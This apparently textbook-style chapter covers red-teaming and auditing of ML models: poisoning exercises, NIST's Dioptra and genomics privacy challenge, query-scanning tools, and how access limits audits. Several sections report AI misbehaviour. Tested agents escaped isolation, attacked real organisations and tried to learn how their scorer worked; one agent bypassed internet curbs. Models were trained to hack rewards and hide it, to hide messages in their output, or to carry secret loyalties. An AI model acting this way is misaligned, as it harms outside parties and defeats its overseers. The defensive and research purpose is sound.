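Red teams can also combine attacks. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) points out that an attacker who knows which records a model learned from can design more precise evasion or extraction attacks. A benchmark that scores each attack separately would not measure how one attack helps another.

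### Why the result is a lower bound

Suppose the red team's best attack has a success rate of S, and the best attack anybody could make under the same rules has a success rate of S*. Apart from chance variation,

S ≤ S*

The gap between them depends on the team's skill, time and access, and nobody knows how large it is.

If testers draw k prompts at random from a collection and none causes a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that collection is below about 3/k. After 300 prompts without a failure, the limit is about 1%. Running more tests lowers the limit, but testers can still infer little from it about the prompts an attacker would write, because an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random.

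A red team can also overstate the danger if it has more access than real attackers would, and its results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter problems. According to Mintz's *NIST Invites AI Developers to Submit Models for Risk Assessment Testing* (2024), NIST's ARIA programme therefore combined red-teaming with ordinary model tests and field tests, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system in realistic settings.

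### A poisoning exercise, step by step

The following exercise on the road-sign classifier is invented.

1. **Agree the threat model and the rules.** Each team may add 100 photographs, with any labels, to a training set of 10,000. It wants the model to read stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs. It knows the architecture but not the defence. The rules also define success, list what the teams must not touch, and name a person who can stop the exercise.
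2. **Isolate the system.** The organisers copy it to machines that can't reach the company's products or the internet. They mark all poisoned data and models, so that nobody uses them in a real product later. Some formats for saved models can run code when a person opens the file, so the organisers treat files from the teams as untrusted programs.
3. **Grant access.** The teams get the clean training photographs and accounts for submitting their own. They don't get the test photographs.
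4. **Attack.** A team submits 100 photographs, the organisers train a model and return a score, and the team revises its attack.
5. **Log.** The organisers record every submission, including the failures, and ask how long each one took. An attack that worked on the first attempt is more worrying than one that took forty.
6. **Score.** For the final ranking, the organisers train several models on each team's best submission, and several controls with 100 clean photographs added instead. They measure attack success on new stop signs, because the teams may have tuned their attacks to the earlier scores.
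7. **Reproduce.** Somebody outside the winning team repeats the attack from the records, with new random seeds.
8. **Repair.** The developer changes the filter or the training procedure.
9. **Retest.** The developer repeats the old attack, then gives the team time to adapt to the repair. Without that second part, the retest is only a benchmark with one attack.

Scoring a poisoning contest takes a lot of computation. With 20 teams, four rounds, three submissions per round and five models per submission, the organisers would train 1,200 models. At ten minutes each, that takes one machine 200 hours. Training only one model per submission until the final ranking would save most of that time, but chance would then affect the scores that teams use to improve their attacks.

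NIST describes red-teaming with Dioptra as exposing models and resources to a red team "in a controlled environment". Dioptra supplies part of that environment, mostly the record-keeping.

| Step | What Dioptra does | What the organisers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Nothing | Write the threat model, the limits and the definition of success |
| Isolation | Runs jobs in Docker containers | Separate the machines and networks |
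| Access | Asks users to log in | Keep the answers and the teams' work apart |
| Attack | Runs attack code as jobs | Supply the model, data and computing power |
| Log | Stores settings, code versions and results | Record the hours spent and any work outside the platform |
| Score | Calculates the metrics that testers have programmed | Choose the metrics and hide the test data |
| Reproduce | Keeps snapshots and the history of jobs | Find an independent person to repeat the attack |
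| Repair | Lets testers swap one defence for another | Decide whether the repair costs too much accuracy |
| Retest | Reruns a saved workflow | Get a team to attack the repaired system afresh |

Because all Dioptra users share one group, the organisers of a contest should probably keep the platform to themselves and accept submissions another way.

### NIST's genomics exercise

NIST held a public red-team exercise in 2025 that tested privacy attacks rather than poisoning. NIST's *PETs Testbeds* explains that the exercise ran on early versions of a separate platform, the Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Testbed, whose code is now public. The exercise is still a useful example because both the organisers and a participant have published results.

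Hospitals could use federated learning to study a disease together without pooling their patients' DNA. NIST used a red-team exercise to find out what the operator of the central server could still learn about the DNA participants kept private. According to the exercise's home page (NIST, 2025), the first phase would use soybean data and the second cancer data, but the second phase used dog DNA instead. For each species, the teams' tasks were membership inference and reconstruction of the genetic data.

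Teams downloaded a pack for each problem, worked on their own computers and sent back a table of predictions. NIST never accepted code. A team could make three attempts before each update of the leaderboard, and only its best score counted. NIST also released some answers for practice, such as the list of training records for one of the four simulated clients in the first problem.

In that problem, the models used 125,767 gene variants to predict which of four colour categories a soybean's seed coat belonged to. Each client had its own small neural network. According to NIST's webinar slides, some clients had about 50 records and others about 200. A network with so many inputs and so few records can easily memorise the records, which makes membership inference easier.

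### What the privacy settings guaranteed

NIST protected some of the models with differential privacy. During training, the software limits how much any one record can change the model and then adds random noise. The parameter ε states how strong the protection is. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible results R,

Pr(result in R with the record) ≤ e^ε · Pr(result in R without it) + δ

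where δ is a small allowance, here 0.00001. A small ε means that the model would probably have come out much the same without the record.

The formula also limits membership inference. If an attacker wrongly labels a share F of non-members as members, the share of members the attacker can correctly identify is at most e^ε · F + δ. With ε = 1 and F = 1%, that is about 2.7%. But the exercise's "high privacy" soybean models in the membership problem used ε = 10. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the limit at the same F is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out an attacker identifying every member. The "low privacy" models used ε = 200, which gives an even weaker guarantee. The noise might still have disrupted attacks at these settings, but only an experiment could show whether it did.

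NIST chose such large values of ε because smaller ones made the models too inaccurate. The organisers wanted at least 70% accuracy on the training data for every client except the smallest. This required an ε of at least 5 for the simplest soybean tasks and at least 20 for the dog data.

### Membership inference

For each of 73 soybean records, the teams had to say which client, if any, had trained on it. Random assignment gets about 26% right. Mitchell reported in *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (June 2025) that most teams had re-identified 20% to 30% of the records. Guessing would do about as well, especially since only the best of several attempts counted. With 73 records, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the best of three random entries would score about 30% on average.

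The entry by de Carvalho Bertoli did much better on the less protected models.

| Entry | No differential privacy | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Carvalho Bertoli | 53.4% | 38.4% | 24.7% |
| Best of seven other entries | 30.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |

This attack combined eight clues. Seven came from simple classifiers in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox that tried to recognise training records from the model's output probabilities, and the eighth was the model's loss on the record. None was reliable alone, so another classifier learned to weigh them using the client whose training records NIST had revealed. It then adjusted to each other client using records known not to be in the training data.

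The scores are 39, 28 and 18 records out of 73. The drop from 39 to 28 could be due to chance, but the drop to 18 is too large for that. The paper compares the 53.4% with the 53% to 60% that good attacks usually reach on standard datasets. But guessing gets half the answers right on the usual tests and only about a quarter here, so the result is stronger than the comparison suggests.

The original entry also relied on human judgement. When the scores pointed to more than one client, de Carvalho Bertoli chose between them by looking at charts, and later turned this into a fixed rule for the paper. Organisers who want to reproduce a winning attack should ask about such decisions early, since no platform records them automatically.

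NIST reports that the most successful attack reached 80% on the most vulnerable client. This is consistent with the 53.4%, which is an average over all the challenge records. The two accounts of the noise's effect are harder to reconcile. NIST writes that the three privacy settings offered similar resistance to the most successful membership attacks, while de Carvalho Bertoli's scores fell to the level of guessing at ε = 10. They may cover different entries or clients, but neither account explains the difference.

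They do agree that strong noise made the models nearly useless. While preparing the exercise, NIST found that membership inference still worked on models that had completely failed at their task. In de Carvalho Bertoli's simulation of more realistic federated training, accuracy on new records was around 93% without noise, 80% to 85% at ε = 200, and 16% to 47% at ε = 10. The exercise also made attacks easier by training each client's model for 100 passes through its data, which encourages memorisation. Its scores may therefore overstate how much a real system would leak.

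### Reconstructing genes

Reconstruction is hard to score because most of a person's DNA is the same as everyone else's. An attacker who always guesses the most common value will be right most of the time and learn nothing. NIST therefore scored the teams on about 30 genes that vary a lot and are largely independent of one another. Together, these genes can identify more than 80% of the individuals in the data.

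On the soybean problem, accuracy on these genes was below 10%, with or without noise. The data format may be one reason. The software stored each genetic letter as one 1 and three 0s, so that C might become 0100. An attack that treats the digits as unrelated numbers can return codes that match no letter, such as 0110 or 0000. It can also look accurate by returning zeros everywhere. When NIST gave credit for the zeros, accuracy rose to nearly the share of zeros in the data.

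NIST gave the dog problem separately to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that helped run the project. Both used attacks that respected the one-digit rule and reduced the number of variables. They recovered up to 40% of the identifying genes.

Better technique may not explain all of the increase from under 10% to 40%, because the species, the data and some of the privacy settings also changed. But NIST attributes the success to the handling of the data format, and the noise levels didn't affect it. A developer who saw only the soybean result might have concluded that the genes were safe, when part of the protection came from attackers not handling an awkward file format.

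### How attacker effort changes the answer

De Carvalho Bertoli also compared the combined attack with a simplified version of LiRA on the same models, which shows the effect of effort more clearly. LiRA is a well-known method that compares the model's loss on a record with the losses expected for non-members. The test used a client with 13 training records and 103 other records, and allowed at most one false accusation.

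| Privacy setting | Members found by simplified LiRA | Members found by the combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 12 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| ε = 200 | 0 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| ε = 10 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

At ε = 200, the combined attack still found four members. A tester who tried only the simpler attack would have concluded that this setting stopped membership inference. These numbers are small, and the seven basic classifiers had trained on some of the same records, which may have helped the combined attack. The simpler attack did better on the unprotected model, so a red team should try both.

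Language models can now do some of this work. One participant, under the name "m00c0w", used the standard version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to create what NIST calls a "highly successful" attack. They gave the model NIST's problem statement and background material on the attacks and software libraries. A red team's failure to find an attack in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what an amateur with a newer model could do.

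Some results may also reflect a lack of effort rather than good protection. In another part of the exercise, teams tried to tell whether a model update had come from data that included a hound. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. Given the dog reconstruction, it would be premature to call this information safe without knowing how many teams seriously tried. Organisers should publish the number of attempts, the hours spent and the AI models used along with the scores.

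### Tools that query a finished model

In 2026, most tools that people describe as red-teaming software send prompts to a finished language model and judge the answers. Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's garak and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect are free examples.

A PyRIT scan runs a scenario against a target, the system under test. The scenario contains the attack strategies, test data and scoring. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* lists scenarios for harmful content, leaks, scams and cyberattacks, among others. PyRIT can hold conversations over several turns and change its approach in response to the answers. It can score an answer with a yes-or-no question, a rating scale or another language model, and it stores every conversation in a database. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a graphical interface for people who prefer to attack by hand. Version 1.0.0 came out in July 2026 and version 1.1.0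 in September, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT*.

Like a virus scanner, the program garak runs a large collection of tests. These "probes" send prompts designed to cause particular failures, such as false claims, insults or the repetition of training data. By default, garak requests ten answers to each prompt, because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. "Detectors" then check each answer for the failure (they don't check whether the model has been poisoned), and garak reports the failure rate for each probe. In an example in NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, a newer ChatGPT model failed many more of the tests with encoded text than an older model, presumably because it was better at decoding the text.

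The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a general framework for testing language models. A tester supplies a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that grades the results. The institute lists ready-made versions of more than 200 benchmarks. Inspect can also test agents that use tools and run their code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access.

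None of these tools trains a model, so they can't supply the clean baseline a tester needs to measure damage from poisoning. If a scanned model makes false claims in 12% of its answers, the cause could be poisoned data or ordinary weaknesses.

A scan is also very unlikely to hit an unknown trigger by chance. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 125 trillion combinations (50,000³). Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take nearly 4,000 years. A natural phrase would be easier to guess, but a clean scan is still weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

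Once a tester has trained a poisoned model and a clean one, the tools can run the same scan on each, with and without the trigger. Suppose the poisoned model answers 85% of harmful requests with the trigger and the clean one answers 6%, so the excess success is 79 percentage points. If they answer 4% and 3% without the trigger, the poison has hardly affected the model's ordinary refusals.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) covers several threats to agents, including "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants misleading text in the notes an agent keeps between tasks. The attack requires no training, so a query tool can test it directly, but it isn't data poisoning in the sense used here.

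### When agents under test reached real systems

Unlike a road-sign classifier, which can only return the wrong label, an agent can send messages, run programs and use websites. If the test environment's isolation fails, the agent can harm people outside it. This happened several times in 2026.

The largest known case began with a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did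 not find until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident. According to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026), the institute noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on July 28. It had been testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that its system had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, some directed at real people. The institute develops Inspect and publishes tools for isolating agents,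 so inexperience is not a convincing explanation for the incident.

These tests deliberately gave the models more freedom than they have in ordinary use, so we can't infer from them how often a commercial product would do the same. However, they show that organisers can wrongly believe a test is isolated and may not discover the mistake for days or months.

The developers responded mainly with pauses and reviews. OpenAI stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the British incident, OpenAI also promised to revisit network access, isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, and the rules for stopping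 a test and raising the alarm, Noqta (2026) reports. The promise covers high-risk tests by outside organisations.

On September 20, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

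The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes three kinds of isolation for its sandboxing tools: which tools the model can use, whether its code can affect the machine it runs on, and what it can reach over the network. A test can have strong isolation of one kind and weak isolation of another. Dioptra's containers keep the software for different jobs apart, but organisers shouldn't rely on them to contain an agent that is good at hacking. Organisers need a network that blocks outside connections, passwords that don't work anywhere else, and an alarm that doesn't depend on the agent's logs.

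Isolation also matters in tests of backdoors like the one described by Hu and colleagues, which makes an agent write a command to download and run an attacker's program. A tester can measure how often the command appears without running it. To see what the agent would do next, the tester can host a harmless file on a fake download server inside the closed network and count how many times the agent fetches it.

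## What an outsider can check

When NIST released Dioptra in July 2024, it said the software could help government agencies and smaller businesses, among others, "conduct evaluations to assess AI developers' claims about their systems' performance". Whether Dioptra can help depends on the claim and on what the developer lets the tester use. Anyone who can query a model can check its accuracy, but checking its resistance to poisoning requires access to the developer's data and training process, which outsiders rarely get.

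### Three kinds of tester

NIST expects developers to test their own models with Dioptra throughout development, buyers to test models before acquiring them, and auditors to check, for example, whether a model complies with a rule.

Outsiders can run the same software as a model's developer, but they rarely have the same access. Internal teams may see a model's parameters and the whole training process, while external researchers often have to rely on queries, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). One reason is that companies keep their data and designs secret to stay ahead of rivals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers decide who gets access to the most advanced models, though it mentions some cases of deeper access, including pre-release tests by the US and British governments' AI institutes. Independent auditors usually have less interest in a good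 result than the developer does, but they also have less access.

A buyer may also need permission to test. *AI Testing*, a note on Dioptra's release by the law firm Pillsbury, advises buyers to check whether their contract or the service's terms of use restrict software testing. It also suggests running Dioptra locally, so that buyers don't have to share the model with anyone else.

### What each kind of access is good for

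*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares several levels of access. Black-box access only lets an auditor query the model, while white-box access includes the model's weights and lets the auditor calculate gradients and fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer made the model, such as training data, code and internal test results.

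The next table applies these levels to four claims that a seller of the road-sign classifier might make. Each row also includes the access listed in the rows above it.

| Access | "It is accurate" | "It resists evasion" | "It has no backdoor" | "It resists poisoning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Can measure it | Can find failures | Can find a backdoor if the tester guesses the trigger | No direct evidence |
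| Weights | Nothing more | Can run stronger attacks | Can scan the model | Can test poisoning only in later fine-tuning |
| Weights and training data | Can look for test images in the training data | Little more | Can search the data for poison | Can test how well a filter finds planted examples |
| Ability to retrain | Can measure variation between runs | Can test defences that change training | Can remove suspicious data and compare the models | Can measure it for a stated threat model |

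Accuracy is the easiest claim to check. Suppose the seller claims 97%, and a buyer gets 94% on 2,000 of its own photographs. The standard error is about 0.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The seller could still object that the buyer's photographs were unusually difficult, so the two should agree beforehand on what kind of photographs to use.

One successful evasion attack disproves a claim that the model resists that attack. A failed attack is weaker evidence of resistance, especially if the tester could only query the model. Casper and colleagues describe many query-only attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of attacks that use the weights. Without the weights, a tester has to estimate the gradient from many of the model's outputs or attack a substitute model.

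Showing that a model has no backdoor is harder, because no practical number of queries can cover every possible trigger. A tester with the weights can run detectors such as those from TrojAI, although some backdoors would escape any efficient test. With the training data, the tester can also look for poisoned examples.

Auditors can learn more from queries if they have a second model for comparison. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the auditor has neither the weights nor the fine-tuning data, but can query a fine-tuned language model and its base model and see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The base model serves as a control, which an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot doesn't have. The method also assumes that the poisoned task is on the auditor's list of tasks to try. If an attacker had poisoned the pretraining data, both models could share the planted behaviour,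 so a comparison might miss it.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes a query-only method for the narrower problem of deciding whether to accept a particular input. The user asks a text classifier for its label and the evidence behind it. The method needs some clean inputs to set its thresholds, but no knowledge of the trigger. This could protect a user from some attacks, but it doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor. Even a detector with a high AUC can let through too many triggered inputs if the user tolerates only a few false alarms.

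### Why a finished model can't show resistance to poisoning

A claim of resistance to poisoning is a claim about what would have happened with different training data. Let T be the developer's training procedure, including any filters, and D the clean data. The developer claims that

S(T(D ∪ P)) ≤ s for every poison P that the threat model allows

where S is the attack success rate and s is the highest rate the developer considers acceptable. A buyer receives only one model, the result of training on the data that the developer happened to use. The claim concerns all the other models that the same procedure would have produced from poisoned data.

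Suppose two developers train the same architecture on the same clean photographs, with the same seed and identical hardware. One of them first runs a filter for poisoned photographs, which removes nothing because there are none. The two models could end up with exactly the same parameters, in which case no test of the finished models could tell them apart. The developers differ only in how they handle data, but the one with the filter would have resisted an attack and the other might not have.

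A tester can show that a developer's process failed to resist a poisoning attack by finding a backdoor in the finished model and tracing it to a few planted photographs. But if a scan finds no backdoor, that may only be because nobody tried to poison the model.

Certified defences also depend on the training process. In the majority vote among models that Levine and Feizi describe, an outsider who sees all the votes can calculate how many images could be inserted without changing the answer. The calculation is valid only if each model was trained on a separate group of images, and the outsider can't confirm that from the votes.

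A buyer who plans to fine-tune a model can test how poisoned data would affect fine-tuning without the seller's help. The buyer poisons some of its own fine-tuning data, trains one copy of the model on the poisoned data and another on the clean data, and compares them. This measures the risk from the buyer's data, but not the seller's resistance to poisoning in earlier training stages.

With the developer's cooperation, an auditor could test the seller's process in two parts. For the road-sign classifier, the auditor might first submit 100 harmless, marked photographs through the route an attacker would use and count how many reach the training set. The auditor would then retrain the model with different numbers of poisoned photographs to find how many a backdoor needs. If 3 of the 100 got through and a backdoor needed 150, an attacker would have to submit about 5,000. These numbers are invented,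 and real poison might pass the filters more or less often than the marked photographs. Still, the test would cover the step of getting poison into the data, which most experiments skip.

### Training a substitute

An outsider who can't retrain the seller's model can train a similar one instead. The results apply to the seller's model only if the differences between the two don't matter, and they often do. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the original network with a ResNet-18, the feature collision attack almost stopped working. An auditor who guessed the architecture wrong could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well the attack works on the seller's model. With language models, the substitute is usually also much smaller than the product, so the auditor has to extrapolate from a small model to a large one.

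Outsiders can still use substitutes to show that an attack is possible and to work out what to ask the developer. For example, if the attack works with one data filter and fails with another, they should ask which filter the developer uses.

An outsider can check more when a developer has published its training data and code. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) used the Pythia language models in some experiments because their developers had published the exact order of the training data. A tester with enough computing power could retrain part of such a model on poisoned data and keep nearly everything else the same.

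A developer could also run the poisoning test itself and give an auditor the records. If it used Dioptra, the snapshots would show which code ran and with which settings. But they wouldn't prove that the developer used the same filters and settings for the product it sells.

### Does Dioptra work only with downloadable models?

In 2024, Inside Telecom's *NISIT'S Dioptra Tool to Assess AI Systems' Cybersecurity Threat Detection* reported that Dioptra worked only with models that people could download and use locally, such as Meta's Llama family, which limited what outsiders could test. Digital Watch's *NIST unveils AI model risk test tool*, from the same year, contrasted these with models like OpenAI's GPT-4, which customers could reach only through an application programming interface (API), a service that lets their programs send queries to the developer's computers.

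The limit may have applied to the 2024 release without extra programming, but Dioptra's design doesn't seem to require it. NIST's *Plugin reference* explains how users register their own Python code, which can query a model over the internet as easily as run one locally. A programmer could therefore write a task that sends each test photograph to a company's API and records the answers, as long as the worker has internet access and the contract permits it. It isn't clear whether Dioptra includes a ready-made task for this.

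Such a task would be enough to measure accuracy and run query-only evasion attacks, but the tester would still need the weights for gradient attacks. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API, which is how Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a Dioptra task could in principle poison the fine-tuning stage as well. No version of Dioptra could poison the original training, because the developer controls that stage.

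### What auditors found with different access

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how access affects an audit, using an "auditing game" described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way training rewarded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model through an API, did not. Goyal, Cen and Ho also recount this result in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

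This suggests that access matters, but only one team worked without the weights and data, and a more skilful team might have succeeded without them. It's also unclear how much the weights and the training data each helped, since the successful teams had both.

Later in 2025, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues) made such tests repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a much more varied set of models. The researchers gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political preference. They planted the behaviour through either sample conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it, making 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). One of the behaviours is a form of data poisoning, in which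 the model hides messages in its output when that output seems likely to become training data.

The investigator, a version of Claude, could always chat with the model it was examining, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

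| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Queries | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | Queries | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose first words the investigator chose, with prompts from a helper model | Queries | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from an automatic auditing program | Queries | 30.9% |
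| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Weights | 22.3% |

None of the tools that used the weights did as well overall as the best query tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes followed false leads. For instance, the "honesty" tool made models admit to faults they didn't have.

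The investigator in AuditBench never saw the training data, which may explain why the results seem to contradict those of the auditing game. In the game, the data may have been the more valuable part of the successful teams' access. The best query tools in AuditBench support this explanation, because they worked partly by getting the models to reproduce material like their training data. For example, one model gave positive feedback only to Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator made it write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

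*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes an experiment with a planted behaviour. Querying the model mostly failed to reveal the behaviour, but checking the training data turned up poisoned examples.

A buyer can't judge from the AuditBench scores how reliable an audit would be. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model. Some of the query tools also need unusual control over the model's input, such as choosing the first words of its answer, which not every commercial service allows. Two audits described as using "black-box access" can therefore differ a good deal, which is one reason Casper and colleagues want auditors to report exactly what access they had.

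### Can more queries make up for less access?

Goyal and colleagues measured how well an auditor could do with different combinations of three resources: access to the model's internal layers, the number of queries, and the size of the program that analyses the answers.

The trade-off depended on the task. When auditors estimated how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people, more queries and a larger program helped more than access to internal layers. When they tried to detect lies by language models, access to one internal layer helped a lot, but access to further layers added little. More access didn't always help when the test included kinds of lies absent from the auditor's training examples.

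In the remaining task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Internal access was decisive for detecting this. The result weakens one argument for audits that rely only on queries, known as black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that the results of black-box testing are certain to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That holds if the auditor's queries reach the same system as everyone else's. A developer that recognises an auditor's account could send its queries to a safer model, so an auditor should also test through ordinary customer accounts where the terms allow it.

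None of the three tasks involved poisoning, so their exchange rates can't be applied to it. More queries can reduce an auditor's uncertainty about the model being audited, but they can't show what model other training data would have produced.

### Why developers restrict access

Developers have three main objections to deeper access. The first is that competitors could use information about a model's design or data. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary queries let people copy some of a model's abilities or extract some of its training data. The second objection is that anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The third is that the training data may contain personal information that the developer has no right to share.

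Casper and colleagues add some less respectable motives, since an audit might reveal poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation or expose it to legal claims. They also quote Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. This position is reasonable for accuracy but wrong for poisoning, because the relevant facts concern the data and the training process.

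The genuine objections are mostly about copies leaving the building, and auditors can often work without taking any. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguards:

- The developer can let auditors run programs on the model remotely without seeing the weights. Auditors might first develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them for use on the real ones.
- Auditors can work at the developer's offices on machines that the developer controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear facilities in this way.
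- Contracts and laws can impose secrecy and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

Remote access is the least settled of these. An auditor who is allowed to run any calculation might be able to reconstruct the weights through a carefully chosen series of requests, and designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem. Contracts can't undo a leak, but Casper and colleagues argue that employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire, may be a greater risk than auditors.

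On-site work seems best for a poisoning audit. The developer already has the real data and the large amount of computing power the auditor needs, and the results are a few accuracy figures and attack success rates that reveal little about the model's design. Cost is a bigger obstacle, because even one extra training run may be too expensive for a large language model. The auditor would probably have to poison only the later stages of training, or a smaller model trained with the same process.

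### Proving which data went into a model

An auditor who gets access to the training data still has to check that it is the data the model was trained on. A dishonest developer could hand over a clean dataset and hide the rest. Choi and colleagues call a method for catching this a "proof of training data". The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

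The method first fixes the random seed, so the developer can't choose a convenient starting point or order of examples. For a dataset with examples d₁ … dₐ, the seed is

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that looks random, and ∘ joins the codes together. The number r lets the developer train more than once on the same data. The seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Changing a single letter in one document would give a completely different seed and order, so the checkpoints would no longer match the declared data.

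The auditor then looks for signs that the model learned from each part of the data when the developer says it did. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss of W on held-out examples − loss of W on d

This is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on d, and declines as the model learns from other data. A fake checkpoint lacks this pattern. The auditor can test a sample of 1% of the data, so the new checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

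The memorisation test can't detect data that the developer didn't declare, because the auditor doesn't have the examples to test. To detect such data, the auditor has to retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next on the declared data and see whether the result is close to the developer's checkpoint. The two won't be identical, because of small differences in the hardware's calculations.

In Choi and colleagues' main experiments, a small GPT-2 model had 18 such segments, so retraining one costs roughly a eighteenth of the whole run. If a developer added a lot of secret data in 9 of the 18, an auditor who retrained 3 at random would catch it with a probability of

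1 − (9/18 × 8/17 × 7/16) ≈ 0.90

If only one segment contains secret data, the probability falls to 3/18, or 17%. Adding a lot of secret data may also cause an unusual jump in the parameters, which the auditor can use to decide where to look.

But backdoors can need very little data. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was 5% of a segment of about 490 million tokens, or roughly 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment totaled about 420,000 tokens, a sixtieth as many. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors. It can also miss small direct changes to the weights, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist in advance.

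A more basic limitation is that the method is meant to catch developers who lie about their data, whereas most poisoning attacks deceive honest developers. If a stranger plants 250 documents on the web and a developer unknowingly collects them, the developer can truthfully declare every document and pass all the checks. The proof would show that the auditor has the right dataset to search, but somebody would still have to find the poison in it. The proof is still useful because, if researchers later discover that a website served poisoned pages, the auditor can check whether those pages were in the declared data.

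### Signed records from secure hardware

Some processors can produce evidence about a computation as it happens, a technique called remote attestation. The chip hashes the program it is about to run and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, so anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A training program could add hashes of its input data and the finished model to the signed record, which would then show that this program read this data and produced this model.

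If the program can't read any other data, this would in principle reveal even one undeclared document, because adding it would change the hash. The auditor wouldn't have to repeat the training and might not need to see the data. A second attested program could search the data for suspicious examples and release only the result, which would answer some of the objections about secrecy and privacy.

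Like proof of training data, attestation cannot detect honest mistakes. If a developer unknowingly trains on a poisoned dataset, a correct signature proves only that the developer used that dataset. The record must also cover every stage of training, because a developer could later fine-tune the model on other data and sell the altered version. A buyer who receives the weights can detect this by comparing the model's hash with the one in the record, but a buyer without the weights cannot.

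The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that the key is secret, because anyone who has the key can sign false records. In 2018, Van Bulck and colleagues extracted such keys from Intel processors with an attack called *Foreshadow*. Intel fixed that weakness, but a developer who owns the machines has plenty of opportunity to look for others.

### What laws and promises require

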